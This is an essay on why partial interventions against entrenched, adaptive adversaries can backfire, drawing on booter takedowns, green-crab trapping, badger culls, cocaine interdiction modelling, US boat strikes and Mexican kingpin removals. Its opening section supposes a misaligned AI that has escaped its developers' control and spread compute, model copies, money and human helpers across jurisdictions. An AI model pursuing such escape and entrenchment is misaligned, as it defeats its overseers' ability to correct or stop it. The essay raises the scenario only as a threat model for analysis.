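# Why partial interventions against an entrenched adaptive adversary can backfire

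## What it means for a partial intervention to backfire

Police forces, regulators, armies and network-security teams often face opponents that they can damage but cannot remove. A navy stops some of the boats on a smuggling route, or a treasury freezes some of the accounts of a firm under sanctions, and the opponent carries on with what it has left. Sometimes the opponent never regains its old strength, but it can also recover within days, move to places the authorities do not watch, become harder to find, or retaliate. Occasionally it ends up stronger than it would have been without the intervention.

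The same question arises for artificial intelligence. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If it escaped its developers' control, it might hold computers, copies of the model, money, accounts and human helpers in many places, under different owners and laws. Removing only some of these would be a partial intervention against an opponent that could respond. Nobody has observed an AI in that position, so the evidence on partial interventions comes from drug traffickers, sanctioned shippers, criminal computer networks and, in some of the cleaner studies, animals.

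### Terms

A partial intervention removes or blocks some of an adversary's assets but leaves enough for it to continue. An asset is anything the adversary can use, such as people, servers, boats, bank accounts or information. Coverage is the share of assets that the intervention reaches, and survivors are the assets that still work afterwards.

Coverage depends on what the defender counts. In December 2022 the FBI and partner agencies carried out a takedown (a coordinated effort to seize or disable the servers, domains or accounts a criminal network uses) against "booters", websites that let paying customers flood a victim with junk traffic until it drops offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seizures closed half of the booters then operating. But two services that accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported survived both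 that wave and the next. Coverage was therefore about half by number of sites and probably lower by number of attacks.

An entrenched adversary has working assets in many places, so no single action removes it. An adaptive adversary observes the defender's actions and changes its behaviour in response. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, contrast terrorist groups with environmental pollutants. Unlike a chemical in a river, a terrorist group has an incentive, and often the ability, to change in response to a protective measure. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) lists terrorism, insider threats and transnational crime as "adaptive risks" for the same reason. An adversary can have one of these properties without the other. Weeds, for example, are entrenched but do not adapt, and a lone burglar who changes his methods in response to local news reports is adaptive without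 being entrenched.

A partial intervention backfires when it leaves the adversary stronger, on a stated measure and by a stated date, than the adversary would have been without it. Everyday usage is looser. The criminologist Grabosky, in *Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention*, treats a programme as backfiring when it makes things worse, no matter who is harmed. The narrower sense is useful because a defender who has strengthened an adversary needs a different remedy from one who has hurt bystanders.

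### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

An action can fail without backfiring. In May 2023 the same agencies seized 13 more booter domains. All the booters came back, after a median of two days, and Vu and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on attacks in any of their four datasets.

The adversary may also take real damage and then recover. The first wave, in December 2022, cut the worldwide volume of such attacks by 20–40% for at most six weeks. In one dataset, the weekly count then rose above its earlier level. That rise alone does not show backfire, since the count might have risen anyway and the temporary drop spared many victims.

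In a third kind of case, the public suffers more while the adversary weakens. Grabosky notes that police crackdowns on drugs may come with more violent crime, so a dealer can lose customers and income while the neighbours hear more gunfire. The harm can also occur without involving the adversary. Grabosky cites the fire at King's Cross station in London, where toxic fumes from anti-graffiti paint raised the number of casualties without benefiting the graffiti painters.

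True backfire is rarer. The best-controlled example is an attempt to clear the invasive European green crab from Seadrift Lagoon in California, described in *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate* (Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues, 2021). Trapping brought the population down from 125,000 in 2009 to under 10,000 in 2013, but by August 2014 the lagoon held about 300,000. Numbers did not jump in four nearby bays where nobody trapped crabs. The traps caught adults, because their mesh let small crabs through, and adult green crabs eat the young. With most adults gone, a whole generation of juveniles survived. To check this explanation, the researchers ran 81 trials in outdoor tanks, each with one adult and five juveniles. The larger the adult was relative to the juveniles, the more often it ate them.

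The crabs had not learned or planned anything, so a partial intervention can backfire even against an opponent with no intelligence if the part it removes was holding the rest in check.

### How a partial blow can help what it leaves behind

Seven mechanisms recur in studies of enforcement and security. Any of them can reduce the benefit of an action, but the action usually backfires only when one mechanism is strong or several operate at once.

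Displacement means that activity moves to places, routes or tools that the intervention does not reach. When Britain required steering-column locks on all new cars from 1970, thieves turned to older cars. According to *Step 49* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police analysts, new cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, while the overall rate of car theft stayed roughly constant. The guide treats this as one of the few documented cases where displacement wiped out most of the gain. The wider record in the Center's *Step 12* is much better. In a Dutch review of 55 studies that looked for displacement, 22 found none, the other 33 found that only some of the crime had moved, and none found that displacement increased crime. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, which the Center also summarises, found that the opposite effect was equally likely.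 CREST Research's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* calls this effect "diffusion of benefit", meaning that crime falls at nearby places and times that nobody targeted. So displacement by itself seldom produces backfire in ordinary crime prevention. The usual explanation is that offenders have difficulty adapting quickly, which may not be true of a large organisation with money and staff.

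Selection makes the survivors harder to find or hit than the original average, even if none of them changes its behaviour, because the intervention removes the easiest targets. In the model of green-crab trapping in *An integrated integral projection model (IPM2)*, with 2,800 of the most effective traps set throughout the year, the population settles at 25% of its untrapped level, and every remaining crab is under 60 mm wide.

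In learning, by contrast, the survivors do change. From each action, the adversary learns something about what the defender can detect. Kenney (1999), in *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, argues that Colombian drug traffickers turned such lessons into routines, kept the innovations that worked, and so outlasted the destruction of the Medellín and Cali organisations. *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures* lists several ways attackers can respond to a defence: they can switch tactics or targets, hide from it, go round it, attack it directly, reorganise, or put up with it.

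Computer intrusions show the mechanism clearly. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its counterparts in four other countries, warns defenders against acting on the first sign of an intruder. If they block the intruder's servers, the intruder can cheaply replace them, and the defenders lose sight of the traffic they had been watching. If they reset a few passwords, the intruder probably has others or can create them. The advisory uses the term "whack-a-mole" for blocking one address at a time without finding out how the intruder got in.

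Fragmentation means that one organisation breaks into several smaller ones, which leaves more groups to watch. This happened to the booter market in 2016, when Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its booter section and banned the advertisements. Sellers scattered to separate Discord and Telegram channels, with no central site. Scattering also hurts the adversary. Vu and colleagues found that the sites that reopened after the 2022 seizures drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals had.

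An intervention that removes some competitors can raise the survivors' profits. Grabosky reports that strict enforcement in the drug trade can drive out opportunistic amateurs and leave well-organised professionals with a stronger market position. This effect is not automatic. Surviving booters took over the lost business after police seized 15 large booter domains in 2018, but they mostly did not after the larger seizures of 2022.

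Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, tested a partial disruption by sorting 392 online participants into small markets of three sellers and four buyers, who traded for 20 rounds. Sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and buyers rated them afterwards. In some markets, each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and buyers did not know that the experimenters were responsible. This cut sellers' earnings by 63% relative to undisturbed markets, but it also concentrated the market, with the largest seller's share reaching 59%, compared with 41% in undisturbed markets. Sellers with more sales were better protected against the failed deliveries. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20% chance of disappointing every customer, while a seller with two had a 4% chance, and if only one purchase failed, the satisfied customer's rating helped to offset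 the angry one's. Scrambling the ratings at the same 20% rate had no effect on the market's efficiency.

Retaliation means that the adversary deliberately does more harm because somebody attacked it. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance summarises a study by LaFree, Dugan and Korte of six British government efforts against republican violence in Northern Ireland. Three seemed to lead to a higher risk of terrorism, two had no apparent effect, and only Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops, showed signs of deterring attacks. Six cases are too few to show whether Motorman succeeded because of its size. The same danger exists on a smaller scale in computer security, where, according to the CISA advisory, an intruder who realises that the defenders have noticed may set off ransomware, which locks up the victim's files. Retaliation is also the mechanism most likely to make the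 four outcomes hard to tell apart, because a group can do more harm this month while using up people and weapons that it cannot replace.

Finally, the defender may lose a method that works only once, such as a surprise inspection. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, quantify this loss for someone who holds a secret way into a rival's computers. Stealth, S, is the chance that the method still works next period if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it still works if the owner doesn't. If V is the method's total value to its owner and w is the discount factor for next year's gains (0.9 in their examples), then using it now gives up w(P − S)V in future value. Their model describes an attacker, but the same calculation applies to a defender with a secret detection technique. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, each use gives up 36% of the method's value. Whether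 to use the method now or wait is a separate question, but an assessment of the intervention should count this loss even when the action itself succeeds.

### Three small calculations

The numbers in this part are invented, and serve only to separate delay, hardening and backfire.

Suppose a population doubles every week and a defender removes 90% of it. The population must grow tenfold to regain its old size, which takes log₂10, or about 3.3 weeks. The removal delays growth but does not backfire. The population would also have kept doubling if the defender had done nothing, so as long as the growth rate is the same in both cases, the reduced population stays at a tenth of its no-action size, about 3.3 weeks behind.

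If two strikes come in quick succession, with no regrowth in between, and each removes half of the remaining assets, a quarter of the adversary's original assets are left (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). But if the adversary learns from the first strike how the defender finds its assets, and the second strike removes only 10% of the remainder, 45% are left (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45). The second strike then removes 5% of the original assets instead of the 25% the planners expected. The adversary has hardened, and every later strike will take more effort per asset removed, but it is still less than half its original size.

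In the third case, the strike raises the adversary's growth rate. An adversary growing by 10% a week loses half its size but then grows by 25% a week, perhaps because the survivors inherit their competitors' customers.

| Week | Size with no strike | Size after the strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 133 | 98 |
| 5 | 161 | 153 |
| 6 | 177 | 191 |
| 8 | 214 | 298 |

Just after week 3 the adversary is back to its original 100, but it is still about a quarter smaller than it would have been without the strike. The strike has not yet backfired, though it might be reported as a failure. After about 5.4 weeks the adversary reaches the size it would have had without the strike, and from then on the strike has backfired. In general, if a strike removes a fraction r and raises the weekly growth factor from g to h, this takes ln(1/(1 − r)) / ln(h/g) weeks. If the strike removed 90% instead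 of 50%, with the same increase in growth, it would take 18 weeks.

Whether the intervention backfires depends mostly on how long the faster growth lasts. If growth falls back to 10% after four weeks, the adversary stays about 17% below its no-action path permanently, so the intervention never backfires. A claim of backfire by this route therefore needs evidence of a sustained change in growth rather than a quick rebound, because small populations with room to expand often grow fast for a while.

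### What counts as evidence

Applying the definition requires a measure, a date and a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Disputes about whether an operation backfired are often about one of these.

Whether a partial intervention appears to have backfired can depend on which outcome is measured. In Britain's Randomised Badger Culling Trial, researchers tested whether killing badgers, which carry bovine tuberculosis, would protect cattle. Bielby, Vial and colleagues (2016) recount in *Localised Badger Culling Increases Risk of Herd Breakdown* that localised culls reduced the number of badgers but significantly increased tuberculosis in cattle, so the culls succeeded by the first measure and backfired by the second. The organisers suspended the localised culls in 2003. Later field studies, which Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly summarise in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence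 and analyses* (2024), suggested that the surviving badgers spread the disease by ranging more widely and mixing more. Widespread culling seemed to do better, reducing tuberculosis inside the culled areas but increasing it up to two kilometres around them. However, Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* that a more plausible analysis of the same data shows no effect of widespread culling.

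Whether an intervention appears to have backfired depends as much on when it is evaluated. Somebody evaluating the trapping programme at Seadrift Lagoon would have called it a triumph in 2013, a disaster in 2014, and a qualified success in 2018. The trapping had clearly backfired by August 2014, but the team kept trapping and held the population at 30,000 to 50,000 from 2015 to 2018, well under the original 125,000.

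The hardest part is the comparison, because nobody can observe the counterfactual, the world in which the defender did nothing. Comparing before with after is a poor substitute, since other things change in the meantime. Vu and colleagues faced this problem because the 2022 seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often fall anyway. They used an interrupted time series, which models the usual trend and seasonal pattern and measures how far the real counts departed from them. They also looked at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, and found a significant drop in two of the four datasets, so they treat their estimate for 2022 as an upper bound.

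Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that received the intervention with the change in a group that did not. Suppose weekly attacks fall from 100 to 90 in a country with a police operation and from 100 to 70 in a similar country without one. Subtracting the second change from the first gives −10 − (−30) = +20, so by this estimate the operation left attacks 20 a week higher than they would have been. Data from the first country alone would not reveal this backfire, because a general decline still brought attacks down there.

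The subtraction relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both countries would have changed by the same amount without the operation. Nobody can check that directly. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) treats similar trends before the intervention as necessary but not sufficient, and warns that a large difference in starting levels often points to other differences that matter. The estimate also depends on whether change is measured in absolute or percentage terms. If the comparison country had gone from 200 attacks to 140, expecting the first country to lose 60 attacks as well gives an estimated effect of +50, while expecting it to lose 30% gives +20. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) advises researchers to justify that choice, plot the gap between the groups period by period, ask whether their data could have revealed a divergence, and report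 how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the result.

A synthetic control helps when no single place is a good comparison. The researcher combines several places that had no intervention, weighting them (say 60% one country, 30% another and 10% a third) so that the blend closely tracks the affected country in the years before the intervention. The blend's later path estimates what would have happened without the intervention, and the gap between that path and the country's actual path is the estimated effect. Researchers often repeat the exercise for places where nothing happened. If those gaps are just as large, the original gap is weak evidence of an effect. The estimate is more credible if the blend matches the country over many earlier years rather than a few months, but no blend can account for a later shock that hits only the affected country.

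An adaptive adversary further complicates all these methods, because the counterfactual has to include what the adversary would have done if left alone. DHS makes a related point that estimates of risk "without controls" approximate the real risk badly, because they remove the defences but ignore how an intelligent opponent would respond to their absence. Displacement can also contaminate the comparison group. Suppose an operation pushes 20 attacks a week out of one country and into the comparison country, so that the first falls from 100 to 80 and the second rises from 100 to 120. Difference-in-differences then gives an estimated reduction of 40, though the total has not changed. Grosholz and colleagues could largely set this worry aside, because genetic data showed that the lagoon's crabs were substantially isolated from those elsewhere. Traffickers and criminal networks can move, so the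 researcher has to look for comparison places that they could not easily have reached, and also count the total across all the places.

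## Cocaine interdiction in Central America

The United States has spent more than 40 years trying to stop cocaine moving north from the Andes. Interdiction means seizing shipments and disrupting routes in the "transit zone", the seas and countries between the coca-growing regions and the US market. It cost $4.7 billion in the 2016 fiscal year, about 18% of federal drug control spending, according to *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019). The aim is to make cocaine scarcer and more expensive to move, so that retail prices rise and fewer people use it.

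### How the routes moved

After interdiction campaigns in Mexico and the eastern Caribbean, Central America became the traffickers' preferred corridor. Trafficking first increased notably in Guatemala and Honduras in the early 2000s, then spread south towards Panama. It probably spread south, even though the cocaine was travelling north, because traffickers had begun to land it earlier on the route and carry it in shorter stages.

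Researchers describe the changes in trafficking routes as the balloon effect and the cockroach effect. In the balloon effect, traffickers move from one route to another, much as a squeezed balloon bulges elsewhere, so patrols have to search somewhere new. In the cockroach effect, a route splits into several smaller ones, so patrols have to search more places at once for smaller loads.

Between 1996 and 2017 the transit zone grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles. A fleet of constant size would have ended the period with 29% as many ships per square mile as it started with. Interdiction was one of several causes of this growth. Magliocca, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models*, also point to the break-up of the big Colombian cartels and the rise of Mexican ones. Comparing maps of the routes before and after therefore cannot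 show how much of the spread the seizures caused.

### The NarcoLogic model

To study interdiction's role, Magliocca's team built NarcoLogic, an agent-based model. Many simulated decision-makers each follow simple rules, and the researchers observe the pattern that results. The model's map covers six countries from Guatemala to Panama, with possible transfer points, or nodes, placed at random on the land best suited to smuggling, which tends to be remote, wooded and close to a border. Cocaine enters from South America and must reach Mexico. A kilogram is worth $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 for every kilometre it moves north, so a journey of 1,000 kilometres roughly doubles its value.

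The model has three kinds of agent. Two Network Agents represent rival trafficking organisations, and each chooses which nodes to use. A Node Agent at each node represents a local transport group, which buys cocaine from suppliers and decides how to divide it among the next buyers along the route. A single Interdiction Agent represents the US task force and its Central American partners. At the baseline setting, it can police 125 route segments a month.

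Each run covers 2000 to 2014 in 180 monthly steps. Every month the Network Agents pick their nodes, and the Interdiction Agent separately picks the segments where it expects the best chance of a seizure. If a shipment crosses a policed segment, the police take all of it. The Interdiction Agent returns to segments that yielded large seizures until the yield drops. Its capacity grows when it seizes more than 30% of the cocaine in transit and shrinks when it seizes less.

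The Node Agents respond to seizures through a risk premium, an extra charge for using a dangerous link. They estimate the chance of a seizure as (s + 2) / (n + 2.5), where n is the number of months they have observed and s is the number of those months with a seizure. (The full formula can give recent months more weight, but the baseline setting counts all months equally.) One seizure in ten months gives 3/12.5, or 24%, and five seizures give 56%. The premium is then updated as follows:

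new premium = (1 − δ) × old premium + δ × (estimated risk ÷ risk threshold)

Here δ is the learning rate, which sets how fast traffickers revise their views. If δ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the old premium is 1 (all invented values), an estimated risk of 56% gives a new premium of 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.2, which raises the price at the receiving node by 20%.

In the model, the Network Agents tolerate losses up to a set percentage of the profit on the month's most lucrative shipment. If that shipment would earn $10 million and the tolerance is 20%, the organisation can absorb losses of $2 million. If it loses $6 million, three times its tolerance, it opens three new nodes (up to a cap) and steers shipments away from the site of the seizure. When losses stay within the tolerance, it drops its riskiest nodes, because every extra intermediary takes a share of the profit.

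Because the nodes fall in random places, the team ran the model 30 times for each setting. They compared the results with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, the US government's record of known cocaine movements, and with a second version of the model that had no Network Agents. The full version reproduced the southward shift, and its volumes were broadly consistent with the recorded ones in seven of the eight areas examined, all except Petén in northern Guatemala. Without Network Agents, the simulated flows were too small or too late almost everywhere except Petén, where they were far too large. Local groups on their own kept using nearby routes and never moved to remote areas such as Darién in Panama. The team had tuned the model on data from five departments (provinces) and Costa Rica, so a match in those places is weak evidence. Atlántico Sur in Nicaragua is a better test because its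 data were not used in the tuning, and the simulated flows there also correlated significantly with the recorded ones.

In the simulation, Panama experienced both effects in turn. The first shipments arrived there in 2006–2008 and went through one or a few nodes, which is the balloon effect. Once the police began seizing shipments, the traffickers divided their loads among many shifting nodes. By 2012, the total passing through Panama had risen even though each node handled less.

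### What more interdiction did in the model

When Magliocca and colleagues increased the number of segments that the police could cover, the police seized more cocaine by volume, but the total value seized was not significantly higher than at baseline capacity. The number of active nodes did not fall either.

The volume of cocaine traffickers lose can be a poor guide to its value, because a kilogram lost in Panama costs the organisation about half as much as one lost 1,000 kilometres further north. Traffickers in the model therefore accept large losses early in the journey and protect the later stages. A police force that counts kilograms would report steady improvement even if the traffickers' finances had barely changed.

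The team concludes that interdiction is the reason trafficking is so widespread and hard to eradicate, but their results support a weaker claim. Testing that conclusion would require removing the police from the model, whereas their main comparison removed the coordinating traffickers. Extra interdiction capacity did not reduce the number of active nodes, but this does not show that interdiction increased it. The model also takes the total amount of cocaine entering Central America from the database, so it cannot show whether interdiction deters anyone from shipping cocaine in the first place, as its supporters hope.

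The model has other limits. Its nodes and links stay fixed for the whole run, so traffickers can switch to a dormant site but cannot create a new one. The team describes the data on this hidden trade as biased, unreliable and incomplete. The model also assumes that police budgets rise and fall each month with the size of the last haul, which real budgets do not do.

### Aiming the patrols better

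One reply to NarcoLogic is that its police were not very good at choosing where to go. The 2022 model replaced them with an optimiser, a program that places patrols to cover as much of the estimated cocaine traffic as possible under given constraints. Each patrol is a "force package", a team with its ships, aircraft or vehicles. The constraints include jurisdiction, since the US Coast Guard cannot enter another country's waters without permission. Sixteen packages were always spread across the Central American countries, and the researchers added up to six in the eastern Pacific and four in the Caribbean. A package that found an active shipment had at least a 10% chance of stopping it.

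Better-placed forces produced much the same result. More force packages led to more successful interceptions and a larger volume seized, but no significant change in the total value seized. The value per seizure fell because traffickers sent smaller loads in shorter, safer stages, and the number of active nodes rose or stayed the same. The optimiser was set to maximise the volume seized, so its success on that measure is not very informative. It also positioned forces based on where cocaine had recently moved, without predicting where traffickers would go next. Magliocca and colleagues caution readers to interpret differences between the scenarios only qualitatively. The simulated traffickers can also switch partners more freely than real ones probably can, which exaggerates how easily the network adapts.

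*Interdicting International Drug Trafficking* (Giommoni, Berlusconi and Aziani, 2021) takes a different approach and finds more support for coordination. It used United Nations records of seizures from 2011 to 2016 to map the cocaine trade as a network of 147 countries and 817 routes. In 52% of all pairs of countries, cocaine could initially travel from one to the other, directly or through other countries. The study then removed transit and consumer countries from the map and measured how fast that share fell. It fell fastest when countries were chosen by their position in the network, for example by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others. It fell more slowly when they were chosen by how much cocaine they moved, and slowest when they were chosen at random. Spain, the main entry point to Europe, scored highest on the shortest-path measure.

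When the researchers deleted single routes instead of whole countries, the advantage almost disappeared. Cutting up to ten routes had little effect, however they chose them, and cutting the busiest routes could do less damage than cutting routes at random. Deleting routes is closer to what a navy can do, since no one can remove a whole country such as Spain from the cocaine trade. The simulated network is also static, so traffickers don't open a new route when one closes. The simulation therefore identifies where a first intervention would disrupt the trade most, but leaves out the adaptation that NarcoLogic was built to study.

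The records behind the map also have gaps. *Evaluating Cocaine Market Interventions* (Collins, Glantz and colleagues, 2025) notes that Mexico reported 35 seizures to the United Nations in 2014, none in 2015 or 2016, and 13,389 in 2017. Giommoni and colleagues averaged over several years to reduce the effect of such gaps, but a country's place on the map still depends partly on how well its officials keep records.

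### Seizures, prices and the case for interdiction

Supporters of interdiction often cite record seizures, but a rise in seizures may mean that the police have improved or, equally, that more cocaine is passing through. Price and purity are better guides to supply, because police or researchers can buy samples and test them. If cocaine becomes cheaper and purer, it is probably not scarce.

The strongest economic argument for interdiction is that prohibition as a whole raises drug prices, which reduces the number of users. Drugs cost far more than they would in a free legal market because smugglers must pay for secrecy and bribes and want compensation for risk. Collins and colleagues, in a study funded by the European Commission, accept this argument but distinguish the total effect of prohibition from the effect of spending a little more on enforcing it. The extra spending appears to achieve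 almost nothing in a mature market. They cite a 2014 review by Pollack and Reuter, which found no good evidence that tougher enforcement raises prices. However, enforcement may delay or severely limit the growth of a new market.

Extra seizures do little because cocaine is cheap to replace near Panama. In the United States it sells for $60 to $100 per gram, or $60,000 to $100,000 per kilogram, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine* (2026). If police seize a quarter of all shipments near Panama, which matches the highest historical seizure rate, a trafficker must send 1.33 kilograms for each kilogram that gets through. At NarcoLogic's Panama price, the extra third of a kilogram costs roughly $1,500, or 1.5% to 2.5% of a kilogram's retail value. Lost boats and danger money for crews would add to that cost.

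Researchers have argued about the evidence on prices since the 1990s. Giommoni and colleagues recount that Crane, Rivolo and Comfort concluded in 1997 that interdiction outside the United States was a cost-effective way to raise cocaine prices and so reduce use. Manski, Pepper and Petrie reviewed the study in 2001, found flaws in its data and method, and judged that it gave no useful findings on cost-effectiveness.

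Supporters also claim that interdiction deters traffickers locally, and the European study offers some evidence for this. One of its cases is Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service with about 170,000 users, many of them in organised crime. Police in France, Belgium and the Netherlands broke the encryption in February 2021 and read more than a billion messages. By March 2024 the Belgian courts had convicted 1,093 people. Belgian customs seized 44 tonnes of cocaine in 2024, down from 121 tonnes in 2023. Cocaine residues in sewage, an indicator of use, also fell in Brussels and Antwerp in the 2023 survey, while they rose in 49 of the 72 European cities tested.

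The wider market was barely affected. Spain, Sweden and Britain reported record seizures in 2024, and the price of a kilogram in Belgium fell between 2021 and 2024. Belgian customs made slightly more seizures in 2024 than in 2023 (134 against 123), but the number above two tonnes fell from 13 to two. That looks like the cockroach effect, with traffickers spreading their risk over smaller loads and less well-guarded ports. It is hard to attribute the local decline to the Sky ECC raids, though, because Belgian seizures kept breaking records for two years afterwards and the ports tightened their security in the meantime.

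Collins and colleagues found no lasting effect on drug markets in any of their six cases, which range from Ireland to Cape Town. None is in Central America. Cocaine remained available after major operations, but because the study has no control group, it cannot establish how cheap cocaine would have become without them. South American production grew fourfold between 2014 and 2024, so even if the price stayed stable, the operations could have kept it from falling.

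### The US strikes on boats

On 2 September 2025 the US military began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. It had previously relied on the Coast Guard to stop such boats, seize the cargo and arrest the crew. By 30 November 2026 it had disclosed 73 strikes, which had killed at least 246 people, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The Defense Department has not published evidence of drugs aboard any of the boats.

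Officials say the campaign is working. In March 2026 a Pentagon official told Congress that drug-boat traffic had fallen by 20% in the Caribbean and 25% in the eastern Pacific. By September the claimed reductions in "illicit maritime activity" had grown to 65% in the western Caribbean, 60% in the eastern Caribbean and nearly 50% in key areas of the eastern Pacific, according to Seapower Magazine's *Officials Provide Update on Operation Southern Spear 1 Year After its Launch* (2026). President Trump has claimed a fall of 97% to 98%, but Curaçao Chronicle's *U.S. Drug Boat Campaign Disrupts Routes but Fails to Stop Cocaine Flow* notes that this figure measures seizures. Southern Command, which runs the operation, will not release the measures it uses, according to Rowland's *US won't say how it knows drug-boat strikes are working*.

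These figures count activity at sea, so they could all be accurate even if no less cocaine were reaching the United States. In July 2026 the Washington Post described an internal assessment by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). According to the version in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), DEA analysts found no effect on the supply or price of cocaine in the United States. Traffickers had turned to larger boats and stayed close to the coast, where US forces are less likely to fire. They also used more aircraft, flying from hidden airstrips on the border between Colombia and Venezuela to Guyana and Suriname, according to Guardian Media. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in March that traffickers were using more aircraft and shipping containers.

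The strikes briefly disrupted the trade. One of the Post's reporters told KSMU (2026) that traffickers paused to assess the situation, and prices rose before falling back. Pentagon officials acknowledged to Congress that the cocaine arriving was no less pure, according to Common Dreams. But US prices are an imperfect test of the Caribbean strikes. Lee Schlenker of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military intervention, says most of the boats sunk there were probably supplying Europe.

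The boat strikes may have left the United States with less intelligence. Investigators can question a captured crew and find contacts on a seized phone, but they can do neither when the boat is destroyed. Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats, while Canada and the Netherlands restricted what they share. Colombia's president ordered a halt to cooperation, then allowed it for seizures that kill nobody. Derek Maltz, a former acting head of the DEA, calls the strikes "a big deterrent" and blames the lost cooperation on politics in those countries. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Small Wars Journal that lasting damage to cooperation would outweigh any short-term benefit from a strike.

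### Backfire, displacement or failure?

Displacement is the best-supported description of both the long campaign in Central America and the boat strikes. Traffickers changed routes, vehicles and load sizes, and these changes followed pressure so closely that coincidence is unlikely. Extra interdiction has also mostly failed to reduce the supply of cocaine to the United States, but because production grew, it may have had a modest benefit that doesn't show up in the price.

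The case that interdiction backfired is strongest when judged by how hard the traffickers are to police. By 2017 they were using more routes across a much larger area than in 1996, and the models plausibly explain how cocaine seizures contributed. But dispersal costs traffickers money, since longer chains of intermediaries divide the profit and remote routes are expensive to reach. No study has shown that they earn more or deliver more cocaine than they would have without interdiction. People living along the new routes have clearly suffered from violence, corruption, land seizures and deforestation, but this harm to bystanders is not evidence of backfire.

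There is also no evidence that the boat strikes have backfired after fifteen months. If they do, the most likely cause will be lost intelligence. If allies and informants stay silent, the Coast Guard could intercept less cocaine than it did before the strikes began.

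## Removing cartel leaders in Mexico

Traffickers can cheaply replace cocaine they lose near Panama, but an experienced leader may be harder to replace. Since the 1990s, governments across the Americas have tried to weaken drug-trafficking organisations by capturing or killing their leaders. The idea behind this "kingpin strategy" is that an organisation without its leader will coordinate badly and move fewer drugs.

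Mexico adopted the strategy on a large scale under President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006. In March 2009 his government published a list of its 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 its forces had captured or killed 20 of them. Over his six-year term, drug-related violence rose by almost 300%. Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise the captures caused.

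### What happened after a leader fell

Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) give the most detailed answer in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*. They studied 18 captures or killings of leaders and 119 of lieutenants in 73 municipalities between December 2006 and December 2010. A leader coordinates the whole organisation across many territories, while a lieutenant oversees its local cells in one area.

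The team counted homicides from death certificates, which go back further than the government's tally of drug-related murders but do not record whether a cartel was involved. So they ran more than a million regressions to find the group of victims whose deaths best tracked the government's tally, and settled on men aged 15 to 39. They left out Ciudad Juárez, which had a fifth of all drug-related murders, because it was far more violent than anywhere else.

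They then made two comparisons. The first used only municipalities where a leader was captured, and relied on the captures happening at different times. The second built a synthetic control for each of these municipalities, usually a blend of about ten places where no ranking cartel member had been captured. Each blend matched the municipality's homicides in each of the six months before the capture and in each of the five years before that. The blends excluded bordering municipalities because violence might have spilled into them.

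In the first six months after a leader was removed, killings of young men rose by 31% in the first comparison and 37% in the second. Killings of everyone else rose by 34% in both. The table gives the synthetic control estimates, with those statistically significant at the 5% level in bold.

| Place and victims | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Where a leader fell: men aged 15–39 | **+37%** | +19% |
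| Where a leader fell: everyone else | **+34%** | +34% |
| Where a lieutenant fell: men aged 15–39 | +9% | −8% |
| Where a lieutenant fell: everyone else | +2% | −4% |
| Next to a leader's municipality: men aged 15–39 | −2% | −4% |
| Next to a leader's municipality: everyone else | +12% | **+30%** |

These estimates are imprecise because leaders were removed in only 13 municipalities. The standard error on the 37% figure implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 75%. The data cannot show whether the local rise faded or continued in the second six months.

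Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened. In neighbouring municipalities useful for smuggling, such as those with a port, an airport or a US border crossing, it raised drug-related killings by about 52% in the first six months, on the government's count. Calderón and colleagues report a 165% rise in the same kind of municipality after the removal of a leader. That figure is relative to other neighbouring municipalities, where killings fell by an estimated 30%, so the net rise is closer to 86%. The 165% estimate is statistically significant only on the government's count.

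By a rough calculation, these local effects probably account for a small part of the killings during the national rise. The 73 municipalities averaged 4.5 killings of young men and 2.7 of other people a month. Increases of 37% and 34% add about 2.6 deaths a month, or 15 over half a year, for a total of fewer than 300 across 18 such episodes. The government counted about 28,000 drug-related killings outside Ciudad Juárez in the same period. The places where leaders were removed may have been several times more violent than average, and the calculation leaves out the cartels' other territories. The estimate may therefore be too low, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

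### Why removing a leader might cause violence

Calderón and colleagues propose four mechanisms, including fights within the organisation over the vacant post and attacks by rivals while it is weak. Rivals may attack especially to control ports and border crossings, where they could tax other traffickers. No court enforces agreements between cartels, so a weakened cartel has little reason to trust a rival's promise to leave it alone.

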